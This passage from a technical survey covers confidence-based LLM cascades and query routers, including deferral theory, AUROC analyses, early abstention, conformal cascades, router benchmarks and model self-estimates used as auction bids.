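The rule leaves out the small model's cost because the cascade runs that model whether or not it escalates. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no other rule does better for two classifiers (models that choose from a fixed set of labels). The same rule works when the share of escalations is limited, because for any limit some value of $c$ gives the best choice of which inputs to escalate.

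An ordinary cascade estimates $p_1$ but not $p_2$. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model has a 35% chance, while on a second query their chances are 60% and 95%. A confidence rule escalates the first query before the second, even though escalating the first gains only 5 points and escalating the second gains 35. Better calibration would not help, because the small model's probabilities are already exact here.

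Jitkrittum and colleagues show that escalating by the first model's confidence is as good as the best rule when $p_1$ and $p_1 - p_2$ put the queries in the same order. This holds, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every query. They name three situations where escalating by confidence tends to fail. The second model may be a specialist that is good at only some kinds of query, so the cascade sends it queries on which it is worse than the first. Some labels may be random, so the first model has low confidence but the second can do no better. The queries may also have changed since training, so the first model's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy.

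A worked example shows how much the second model matters. Of 1,000 queries, the small model gets 700 right and the large one 850. The cascade escalates the 300 on which the small model is least confident, and the small model had 120 of those right. It therefore keeps 700 queries with 580 correct answers. The result now depends on how many of the 300 the large model gets right:

| Queries escalated | Right among those kept | Right among those escalated | Accuracy |
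|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | – | 70% |
| 300 at random | 490 | 255 | 74.5% |
| 300 least confident, large model gets 180 | 580 | 180 | 76% |
| 300 least confident, large model gets 240 | 580 | 240 | 82% |
| All | – | 850 | 85% |

The third and fourth rows use the same small model with the same scores. At 76%, each escalation gains 0.2 correct answers on average, only slightly more than the 0.15 gained by escalating at random. At 82%, it gains 0.4. If the operator requires a gain of at least 0.25 correct answers per call, escalating is worthwhile only at 82%. At 76%, the large model is right on 60% of the escalated queries and 96% of the others, so the two models tend to fail on the same queries.

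### Two AUROC terms

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turns this dependence into an equation. Put the queries in order of the small model's score and escalate the lowest fraction $t$. Call the resulting accuracy $a(t)$. Escalating the same fraction at random gives $\bar a(t)$, which lies on a straight line between the two models' accuracies. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be 1 when the small and large model are right and 0 otherwise. Then, averaged over all escalation rates, the advantage over random escalation is

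$$\int_0^1 [a(t)-\bar a(t)]\,dt = \Gamma(U_1)-\Gamma(U_2),$$

$$\Gamma(Y)=\pi_Y(1-\pi_Y)\bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}(s_1,Y)-\tfrac12\bigr),$$

where $\pi_Y$ is the share of queries with $Y=1$. Both terms use the small model's score $s_1$. The first measures how well it predicts the small model's own correctness, and the second how well it predicts the large model's. A score that predicts both equally well may be worth very little.

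To prove this, let $\rho$ be a query's position in the ordering, from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most. A query escalates when $\rho < t$, so the advantage at $t$ is the average over queries of $(U_2-U_1)(\mathbf{1}[\rho<t]-t)$. Integrating over $t$ turns the second factor into $\tfrac12-\rho$. Since $\rho$ has mean $\tfrac12$, the result is $\mathrm{Cov}(U_1,\rho)-\mathrm{Cov}(U_2,\rho)$. For a binary variable with mean $\pi$, the covariance with $\rho$ equals $\pi(1-\pi)(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12)$.

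In the worked example, assume that the score only splits the queries into the 300 and the 700, with no useful order inside either group. Its AUROC for the small model's correctness is then 0.71, so the first term is 0.045. Its AUROC for the large model's correctness is 0.79 if the large model gets 180 of the escalated queries right and 0.56 if it gets 240 right, so the second term is 0.0375 or 0.0075. The average advantage over random escalation is therefore 0.75 points in the first case and 3.75 in the second, although the small model and its score are the same in both.

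The equation compares policies at equal escalation rates, but their costs may still differ if one escalates longer queries. It also averages over all rates, so it does not show which of two scores is better at a particular threshold.

### Two models or more

FrugalGPT used cascades of three models but did not compare them with the best pair. Bouchard made that comparison with eight models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, academic questions, two kinds of factual question and programming. Bouchard used nine confidence scores, five taken directly from token probabilities and four learned, and left out stated confidence and sampling agreement because they need extra model calls.

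The experiment used 50 random splits of the queries, with half for choosing the models and thresholds and half for testing. The search covered 500 budgets, from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one. Two-model cascades beat the best single model affordable at each budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the score. At low budgets, this baseline is weaker than the most accurate single model, which costs too much to use.

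Bouchard compared a limit of two models with limits of three, four and five, using nine scores and five benchmarks. In 118 of the 135 comparisons, allowing more models did not improve average test accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting was part of the reason. The search often chose longer cascades because they looked better on the tuning data. Even when Bouchard tuned and tested on the same queries, which removes that problem, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

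The two-model rule extends to longer cascades. When the thresholds are optimal, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected extra cost is the same at each one. If one threshold had a higher ratio, the operator could gain accuracy at the same total cost by escalating more queries there and fewer elsewhere. The extra cost includes all the later models a query may reach.

Bouchard then simulated better confidence scores to find out why deeper cascades did not help. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model's correctness. When the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether each model was right, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard next made the scores also depend on how often the other seven models failed on the query, while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. When this dependence was strongest, a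 third model no longer helped on any benchmark.

| Simulated score, AUROC 0.9 for the first model | Its AUROC for the later answer | Advantage over random escalation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, own correctness only | 0.71 | 5.7 points |
| TriviaQA, strongest mix of shared difficulty | 0.91 | 2.0 points |
| SimpleQA, own correctness only | 0.59 | 3.2 points |
| SimpleQA, strongest mix of shared difficulty | 0.79 | −1.8 points |

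As the last row shows, a score that detects the first model's errors very well can direct escalations worse than chance, because it mostly selects queries that the later models also miss. The depth result comes from a single pool of models and is averaged over budgets, so a third model might still help at a particular budget.

### Errors that the next model can correct

Real scores often detect errors better than they detect correctable errors. Pishehvar and colleagues tested the entropy of ten sampled answers on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Its AUROC was 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but 0.734 for detecting errors that the large model corrected. On a second sample of 150 problems, the AUROCs were 0.863 and 0.648.

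Pishehvar and colleagues explain the gap by difficulty. Both models solve the easy problems and fail on the hardest, so escalation helps most on problems of medium difficulty. A score that rises steadily with difficulty escalates the hardest problems first, although the large model can't solve them either. When the researchers ranked problems by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, the AUROC was 0.649 for predicting the small model's errors and 0.522, about chance, for predicting errors the large model could correct.

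The entropy score still made a useful cascade. The small model alone got 37.2% right and the large model alone 48.4%:

| Share escalated | Accuracy | Accuracy if escalated at random | Escalations where the small model was already right | Escalations that replaced a right answer with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
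| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 8.5% |

Accuracy peaked above that of the large model. Beyond the peak, further escalations replaced more and more right answers with wrong ones.

A strong AUROC can mislead, as a control experiment shows. On computer-generated arithmetic problems, the same entropy score detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple text pattern that counted the digits and operations in the question got 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model. Even a perfect selector would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 points on these problems. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend reporting such a difficulty baseline by default. On GSM8K, the entropy score clearly beat this baseline.

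Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested how much the value of confidence depends on the task and language. They paired a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with a larger one (3 to 4 billion) in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, and used multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The confidence score was the small model's probability margin. The AUROC below measures how well this score identified the errors that the larger model corrected, averaged over the three families.

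| Task | AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random at 50% escalation | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 11–12% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 21–28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 64–67% |

Confidence was almost useless on the third task. Even on the 20% of questions where they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Choosing better questions to escalate would have helped, since an oracle escalating half the questions would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, compared with 20% to 25% for the confidence rule. However, even the larger models got fewer than 30% of these questions right. The result is a reason to be cautious about using very small models on tasks far beyond them, and it may not apply to stronger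 pairs of models.

The same cascade also escalated questions in some languages more often than in others. Hossen and colleagues ranked the questions in all four languages together and escalated the least confident half. The gap between the most and least escalated languages was largest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, at 30.3 percentage points. Across the nine combinations of task and model family, English had the lowest escalation rate in five and averaged 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla. Ranking the languages together assumes that a given margin means the same thing in every language, which may be as wrong as assuming it for two different models.

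Hossen and colleagues equalized escalation rates by ranking each language separately and escalating the same share of each. This made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine settings. English gained 1.35 points on average, and the other languages lost between 0.26 and 0.56. Equal access to the larger model did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages, so an operator who wants equal accuracy would need a different rule.

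In timing tests, escalating a quarter of the questions cut running time by 28% to 58% compared with always using the larger model, and escalating half cut it by 1% to 32%. The escalated questions could be longer than average, so the share escalated was an imperfect guide to running time.

### Training a score to predict the gain

If the best rule depends on $p_2 - p_1$, it is natural to train a score to predict that difference. Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed this for classifiers, with training labels that record whether the second model was right and the first wrong. For models that write text, the method also needs a way to turn a sequence of token probabilities into input for the score.

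*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual ways of combining token log-probabilities into a confidence score are biased by length. Summing them makes long answers look uncertain, so the cascade escalates too many of them. Averaging overcorrects, so the cascade escalates too many short answers. Either score can also hide one very uncertain token, such as a name, among many predictable ones.

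Gupta and colleagues instead use quantiles of an answer's token log-probabilities. The 0 quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token, and the 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the tokens fall below. In French-to-English translation, the 0 quantile caught repeated phrases and unknown symbols, while the 0.8 quantile tended to escalate short, uncertain translations. No single quantile worked best on every task, so they gave a small neural network a set of quantiles, together with the sum and average of the log-probabilities. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict when the large model was right and the small one wrong.

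The tests used a pair of models from Google's FLAN-T5 family and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against escalation rate. On TriviaQA, this area was 15.5% higher than for random escalation with the learned rule, 3.6% higher with the average of the token probabilities, and 13.1% lower with their sum. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the learned rule gained 10.4% and the other two did slightly worse than random. On other tasks, the choice of summary made little difference. On film reviews, for example, every summary of the token probabilities gained 1.15%. Adding information from an early layer of the large model raised the gain on TriviaQA to 19.6%, but the cascade then has to run part of the large model before it decides whether to escalate.

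The results for Bouchard's newer models are less clear. One of the nine scores used token-probability features to predict the gain from escalating. In two-model cascades, it was slightly better than the best untrained score on TriviaQA and mathematics but worse on SimpleQA. Another used numerical representations of the question and answer text to predict the gain. It was the best of the nine on TriviaQA, mathematics and programming, but the worst on MMLU. It overfitted badly in longer cascades, and its SimpleQA result was 4.5 points lower when the cascade could use five models instead of two. In principle, the gain is the right target, but with about a thousand labelled queries or fewer, it is not reliably easier to learn than the first model's errors.

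### Abstaining early

Some queries are too hard for every model, and an ordinary cascade spends the most on these. In medicine or finance, it may be better to give no answer than to risk a wrong one. The simplest design lets the last model abstain when its confidence is too low, but only after the cascade has paid for every model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) lets earlier models abstain too. Each model except the last has two confidence thresholds. The cascade returns the model's answer if its confidence score is above the upper threshold, escalates if the score is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one.

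The thresholds minimise a loss that combines errors, cost and abstentions:

$$\Pr(\text{a wrong answer is returned}) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\Pr(\text{the cascade abstains}).$$

The user sets $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$ to weight cost and abstention relative to errors. The method relies on the same queries being hard for different models. This overlap makes escalation less useful, but it lets a small model predict when a large one would abstain.

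In an example from Zellinger and colleagues, the large model would abstain on 30% of queries. The small model identifies a fifth of those in advance, and the large model would also have abstained on 80% of the queries where the small model abstains early. The cascade then stops early on 7.5% of queries. If stopping early cuts a query's cost tenfold, total cost falls by 6.75%, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

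Across six benchmarks, early abstention lowered the loss by 2.2% on average compared with abstaining only at the last model. Cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. Errors fell partly because the cascade answered fewer questions, so the loss is a fairer measure than the error rate. On GSM8K, early abstention lowered the loss by 12% in a cascade from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 405-billion one, but raised it by 12% in a cascade between two Qwen models. Most of the benefit came when users cared about cost and did not mind abstentions.

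### Conformal Cascade

Ordinary thresholds don't guarantee an error rate. An operator who wants at most 5% wrong answers has to tune the threshold on labelled data, and the result may not hold for new queries. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. If a model's set holds exactly one answer, the cascade uses that answer. Otherwise, it escalates the query.

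To build the sets, the operator picks an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ and collects $n$ labelled queries. Each model answers each query 16 times. An answer's score is 1 minus its share of the samples, so common answers have low scores. The operator sorts the scores of the correct answers and takes the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the cutoff. For a new query, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

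Suppose the 16 samples give 10 votes for A, 4 for B and 1 each for C and D. The scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a cutoff of 0.50 only A is in the set, and the cascade returns it. With a cutoff of 0.80 the set is A and B, so the cascade escalates.

For each model on its own, the set contains the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. This doesn't require the model to be calibrated, but it does require the labelled and new queries to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are drawn at random from the same source. The guarantee is an average over all queries. A cascade returns the small model's answer only when the set contains a single answer, and the guarantee may not hold for those queries alone.

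With 1,000 queries and an $\alpha$ of 0.10, the small model's sets may miss the right answer on 100 queries. If 250 of the sets hold a single answer and all 100 misses are among them, 40% of the answers the small model returns are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. Misses could plausibly concentrate this way because a set that contains every option can't miss. Ding's audit also found many questions on which GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

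Dou and colleagues therefore prove two bounds on the share of all queries on which a cascade accepts a wrong answer from a one-answer set. Without further assumptions, the share is at most $K\alpha$ for a cascade of $K$ models, because each model can contribute at most $\alpha$. To guarantee a share of at most 10% with two models, the operator must set $\alpha$ to 5%. The tighter bound of $\alpha$ requires selection preservation, the assumption that each model's sets still contain the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time on the queries where the cascade stops at that model. Conformal prediction does not imply this assumption. Neither bound covers queries on which the last model's set has several answers or none, where the cascade returns the most common answer.

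In tests with two Llama models and $\alpha$ at 0.10, the sets missed the right answer on at most 12% of queries in six of eight benchmarks. The other two miss rates were 12.4% and 13.0%, above the target but well below the 20% that the weaker bound allows. These rates are averages over both models, so they do not directly test selection preservation. Four of the rates were exactly zero, probably because the sets were too large to be useful. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the small model's typical set contained every option, and the cascade escalated every query.

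Dou and colleagues also compared Conformal Cascade's accuracy with that of simpler rules based on agreement or entropy, using four model families and 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. Conformal Cascade was more accurate in 49 of the 72 pairings of model family and benchmark, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17. The differences ranged from 4.6 points better to 4.5 points worse. They used the test data to choose the best settings for both Conformal Cascade and the simpler rules, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either would be with settings fixed in advance.

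The cost savings depend on how often the small model's set has a single answer. If the larger model costs 2.7 times as much, the cascade is cheaper than always using the larger model only when the small one keeps more than 37% of queries. On MMLU the small Llama kept 31%, and the cascade cost 2.86 units for 75.1% accuracy, against 2.70 units and 74.8% for the larger model alone. Both costs assume 16 samples from each model. A single answer from the larger model would cost about a sixteenth as much, so an operator who does not need a majority vote could find the cascade much more expensive than one direct call.

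## Routers that choose a model before it answers

A router chooses a model from the query alone, whereas a cascade scores an answer that already exists. For each model $m$, the router estimates the probability $\hat p_m(x)$ that $m$ will answer query $x$ correctly. It picks the model with the highest estimate, after a deduction for cost if price matters.

### Forecasts from past queries

Most routers learn from a table of graded results, which records whether each model got each training query right. The simplest way to use the table is nearest neighbours. The router turns every query into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new query it finds the $k$ closest training queries, $N_k(x)$, and takes each model's success rate on them:

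$$\hat p_m(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} Y_{j,m},$$

where $Y_{j,m}$ is 1 if model $m$ got training query $j$ right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new query is about contract law, and that on its 20 nearest neighbours model A got 14 right and model B got 17. The forecasts are 0.70 and 0.85, so the router picks B. A close relative, Avengers, sorts the training queries into clusters and sends each new query to the model with the best record in its cluster.

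Other routers replace the lookup with a trained classifier, usually a small neural network that reads the embedding and has one output per model. Separate outputs are useful because several models often get the same query right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* warns that arbitrarily labeling one of those models as the best adds noise to the training data.

RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) learns from preferences instead. Its training data record which of two models' answers won a comparison, so it can also learn from requests that have no answer key. It estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if the estimate is above a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money. The estimate does not forecast the accuracy of either model. It also reflects flaws in the comparisons, since people may prefer the better written of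 two wrong answers.

### How well routers do

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on common data. The benchmark has one pool of small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and one of large models. The two pools give a similar picture:

| Average accuracy | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 large models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
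| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9% (Avengers) | 68.6% (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

As the fourth row shows, a rule that looked up which dataset a query came from and always used the best model for that dataset would beat every router in both pools. The routers seem to have learned mainly to tell mathematics, programming and general knowledge apart. Better embeddings hardly helped. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 23 million parameters lowered the accuracy of Avengers only from 71.9% to 71.0%.

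RouteLLM, choosing between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, averaged 67.7%, 1.7 points above GPT-5 alone. Most of that margin comes from ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests graded by another language model, and the scores there look inconsistent. One setting of a router called GraphRouter cost the same on ArenaHard as Qwen3-235B, so it probably chose that model every time, yet it scored 85.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.2%. Without ArenaHard, RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 shrinks to about 0.7 points.

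Routing is also used commercially, and Li and colleagues name GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni as products that route queries in real time. The one commercial router they tested was the automatic mode of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets where it had a score, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5. OpenRouter's pool included GPT-5, so the router could have matched that figure by always choosing it. The router cost about 23% less than GPT-5, which suggests it was partly optimising for price. The test measured only answers and costs, so it can't show what signals OpenRouter uses or whether a confidence score is one of them.

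Lu and colleagues ran 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that elaborate methods had almost no advantage over simple ones. The best router averaged 77.01%, and nearest neighbours averaged 76.95%. The best configuration on each benchmark still fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. They call this pattern the routing plateau.

### Why the gap to the oracle persists

Much of the gap comes from queries that only a few models can answer. Lu and colleagues call a query hard if no more than three models, or 30% of a larger pool, get it right. Hard queries accounted for 9% to 43% of each benchmark but 53% to 81% of the gap. On these queries the routers kept choosing much the same models as they did overall, those with the best general record, although the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Avengers, which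 scored 24.6% on the 12% of test queries that at most three of the 20 small models got right.

Routers with similar overall accuracy can behave differently. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for 70% of queries but had nearly equal accuracy, because the queries that only one router got right were split about evenly between the two.

Router forecasts are weak at distinguishing between models within a single query, as measured by concordance. Concordance is the share of model pairs, with one model right and the other wrong on the query, in which the router gave the correct model the higher forecast. It is like an AUROC computed across models, with 0.5 as chance. On Lu and colleagues' benchmark of nine models, nearest neighbours reached 0.665 and the other routers scored between 0.637 and 0.667.

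Lu and colleagues gave eight routers thirteen times as many training queries, a larger embedding model and full fine-tuning. The routers' average accuracy rose by only 1.24 points, leaving it 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same extra data and larger embedding model, but no fine-tuning, matched that average.

Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because the oracle uses information that no router has. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* makes this precise. Let $Z$ be whatever the router can see before choosing, and let $\mu_m(Z)$ be the true chance that model $m$ is right given $Z$. The best possible router picks the largest $\mu_m(Z)$, while the oracle picks a model after seeing the outcomes $Y_m$, so

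$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_m \mu_m(Z)\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_m Y_m\bigr].$$

Suppose a router can't distinguish between the queries in a group. Model A is right on 70% of them, model B is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The best router always picks A and scores 70%. An oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%. The 18-point gap remains even though the router's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because nothing in the query shows which model will succeed.

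The same paper measured how much of the gap between the best single model and the oracle routers recover, using eight models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The gap was 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best router that saw only the prompt recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of it. After correcting for the choice of the best among many routers and models, this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though each test set had only 200 to 300 questions. Other routers might still recover more of the gap, since the poor results may reflect how the tested routers learn rather than what the prompt contains.

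### Asking the models beforehand

A system can also prompt each candidate model to estimate the probability that it would succeed at the task before attempting it. This requires one short call per model, and the estimate might reflect something about the task that a table of past results misses.

Models' estimates of their own success are usually too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still distinguish the tasks they could solve from the others better than chance. AUROC, which measures this ability, improved with general capability only among the Claude models, which mostly started lower than several Llama and GPT models.

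Longer tasks are harder to forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each of which can take an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) up to about 15 minutes. Before each attempt, another agent built on the same model read the task and the code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 tasks, even the first two are hard to distinguish from chance. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the tasks.

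Such estimates give a router little basis for choosing a model. If an estimate above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the three models made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, and the shared forecast was right only 13% of the time.

Smaller models seem to overestimate their chance of success more than larger ones do. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate this chance on command-line tasks. On one benchmark the estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 points for the large model GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its success rate fell, so the excess grew by 2 to 3 points. A router that took these estimates at face value would overrate the small models most, and by more on harder tasks, where a strong model is most useful.

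### Bidding for tasks

Some systems turn the self-estimate into a bid. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, argue that an auction is worthwhile only if a model's estimate adds something to what the operator already knows. They asked six models for their chance of solving each of 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of software repairs, and for the number of tokens they would need. They then computed the payment at which each model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

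$$b = \frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1-p)}{p},$$

where $p$ is the stated chance of success. In the simulated auction, one model at a time faced a random price limit between $0 and $1, and it won the task if its bid was below the limit.

| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
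| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks, but Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions because its estimates led to lower bids. Leaving out token costs, the formula gives a bid of $0.15 for Gemini's average estimate and $1.16 for GPT-5.2's, which is above every possible limit. With accurate estimates, both would have bid $0.48. Gemini also made the largest profit, $0.30 per task, because it usually succeeded and, with only one bidder in each auction, displaced no other model.

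Overconfidence hurt performance when the models competed for tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan had all six bid on 50 tasks, with a second model taking over if the first failed. This auction solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions solved 24. The advantage probably came from having six models rather than from the bids, because the models solved 27 tasks when GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and assigned the models, and 23 when the auction was repeated. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the drop to Gemini, whose overconfident bids won it tasks that it then failed. The two auction runs differed by six tasks, so none of these comparisons is firm.

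When each model's prompt included a short summary of its own success rate and past overconfidence, the mean chance of success stated by the six models rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true 79.0%. The forecasts were still slightly worse, by Brier score, than giving every task the average success rate. An operator who has that average can use it directly, so to be useful the bids would need to show which tasks are harder than usual.

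Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, auctioned the separate steps of a problem between two models. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the step went to the higher bid after a small deduction for cost. The table compares the stronger model working alone with the auction, before and after calibrating each model's confidence on past results:

| Accuracy | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | SciCode | SPIQA | MathVision |
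|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 89.5% | 68.1% | 44.2% | 48.2% | 53.3% |
| Auction, raw confidence | 90.0% | 67.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| Auction, calibrated confidence | 93.3% | 71.9% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks, and the exception, AIME, has only 30 problems. With calibrated confidence it did better on all five, though by only 0.2 points on SciCode. Only part of the gain on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, came from the bidding. Splitting the questions into steps had already raised the single model to 70.0%, and the auction reached 70.7%, or 71.9% when it also learned from the correct answers as it went along. SPIQA, which asks questions about scientific papers, is stronger evidence for the auction. One of the two models used there was better at finding the relevant material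 and the other at reasoning about it, so there was more to gain from choosing between them.

### Estimates before and after an answer

Routers and cascades use the same kind of estimate at different times. Dekoninck and colleagues build a common theory on this. For a router with a limited average budget, they prove that the best rule is to choose the model with the highest

$$\hat q_m(x) - \lambda\,\hat c_m(x),$$

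where $\hat q_m$ is the estimated quality of its answer, $\hat c_m$ its estimated cost, and $\lambda$ a price on cost that is set to fit the budget. Ties between models may have to be broken at random to spend the budget exactly.

They then treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. Once some models have answered, the choice is between stopping and continuing through the next model, the one after that, and so on. Each option is worth

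$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_i)\bigr] - \lambda\sum_{l=1}^{i}\hat c_l,$$

where $i$ is the last model that would run, and the cascade continues if any option beats stopping. The maximum means that a sequence of models counts as being as good as its best answer, which is realistic only if the system can recognise that answer.

In one example, two models have estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. The first writes a long answer with 30% confidence, so the system lowers the quality estimates to 0.3 and 0.6 and raises the estimated costs to 1 and 2. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 and running the second model is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the cascade continues. It would stop if $\lambda$ were 1. The usual cascade, which applies a fixed threshold to the current model's score, is the special case in which the estimates for later models don't vary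 with the query.

The theory implies that a cascade is worthwhile only if the estimate made after an answer is much better than the one made before it. In a simple case, both models answer the easy half of the queries correctly, but only the large model answers the hard half correctly. A call to the small model costs 1 and a call to the large one costs 10. The router sends the hard half straight to the large model, while the cascade tries the small model on every query and then escalates the hard half. Model calls therefore cost an average of 5.5 per query with the router and 6 with the cascade.

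| When the system can tell easy from hard | Router | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 100% right, cost 5.5 | 100% right, cost 6 |
| Only after the small model answers | 75% right, cost 5.5 | 100% right, cost 6 |
| Never | 75% right, cost 5.5 | 75% right, cost 6 |

The cascade always costs 0.5 more because it also runs the small model on the hard queries. The extra spending brings a benefit only in the middle row.

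Dekoninck and colleagues found the same contrast. On SWE-Bench, they checked each attempted repair with the benchmark's own tests, so the estimate was perfect after the attempt but poor before it. On a mixture of mathematics and programming queries, each query's type was known and one model specialised in each type, so the early estimate was good. The third row shows the more common situation, with noisy estimates at both stages. The figures are areas under the curve of quality against cost, and the baseline divides queries among single models at random to fit the budget.

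| Task | Baseline | Router | Threshold cascade | New cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics and programming, Qwen models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

Cascade routing, which can start with any model and move to any other, did at least as well as the better of the two approaches each time. The threshold cascade did badly on SWE-Bench even though its check was perfect. The tests only pass or fail a repair, so the threshold could either accept every first attempt or keep escalating until a repair passed, even on tasks no model could solve. With noisy estimates, cascade routing beat the baseline by only 1.2 points on multiple choice with Llama models. With Gemma models, it led by 3.2 points on multiple choice and 5.6 points on questions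 the models answered after written reasoning.

One system can use both estimates. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, trained a probe on a small model's hidden state to predict, before the model answers, whether it knows the answer. If the probe's score is too low, the query goes to a larger model. Otherwise the small model answers, and the system keeps the answer only if its token probability is at least 0.9. On MMLU, a system combining Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 83.2% and used 36% less computation than the larger model alone, which scored 83.6%. Without the probe, the reduction in computation was about the same, but accuracy fell to 82.3%. On the harder GPQA, which the probe had not trained on, it passed only 21 of 448 questions to the small model, and the system used only 4% less computation.

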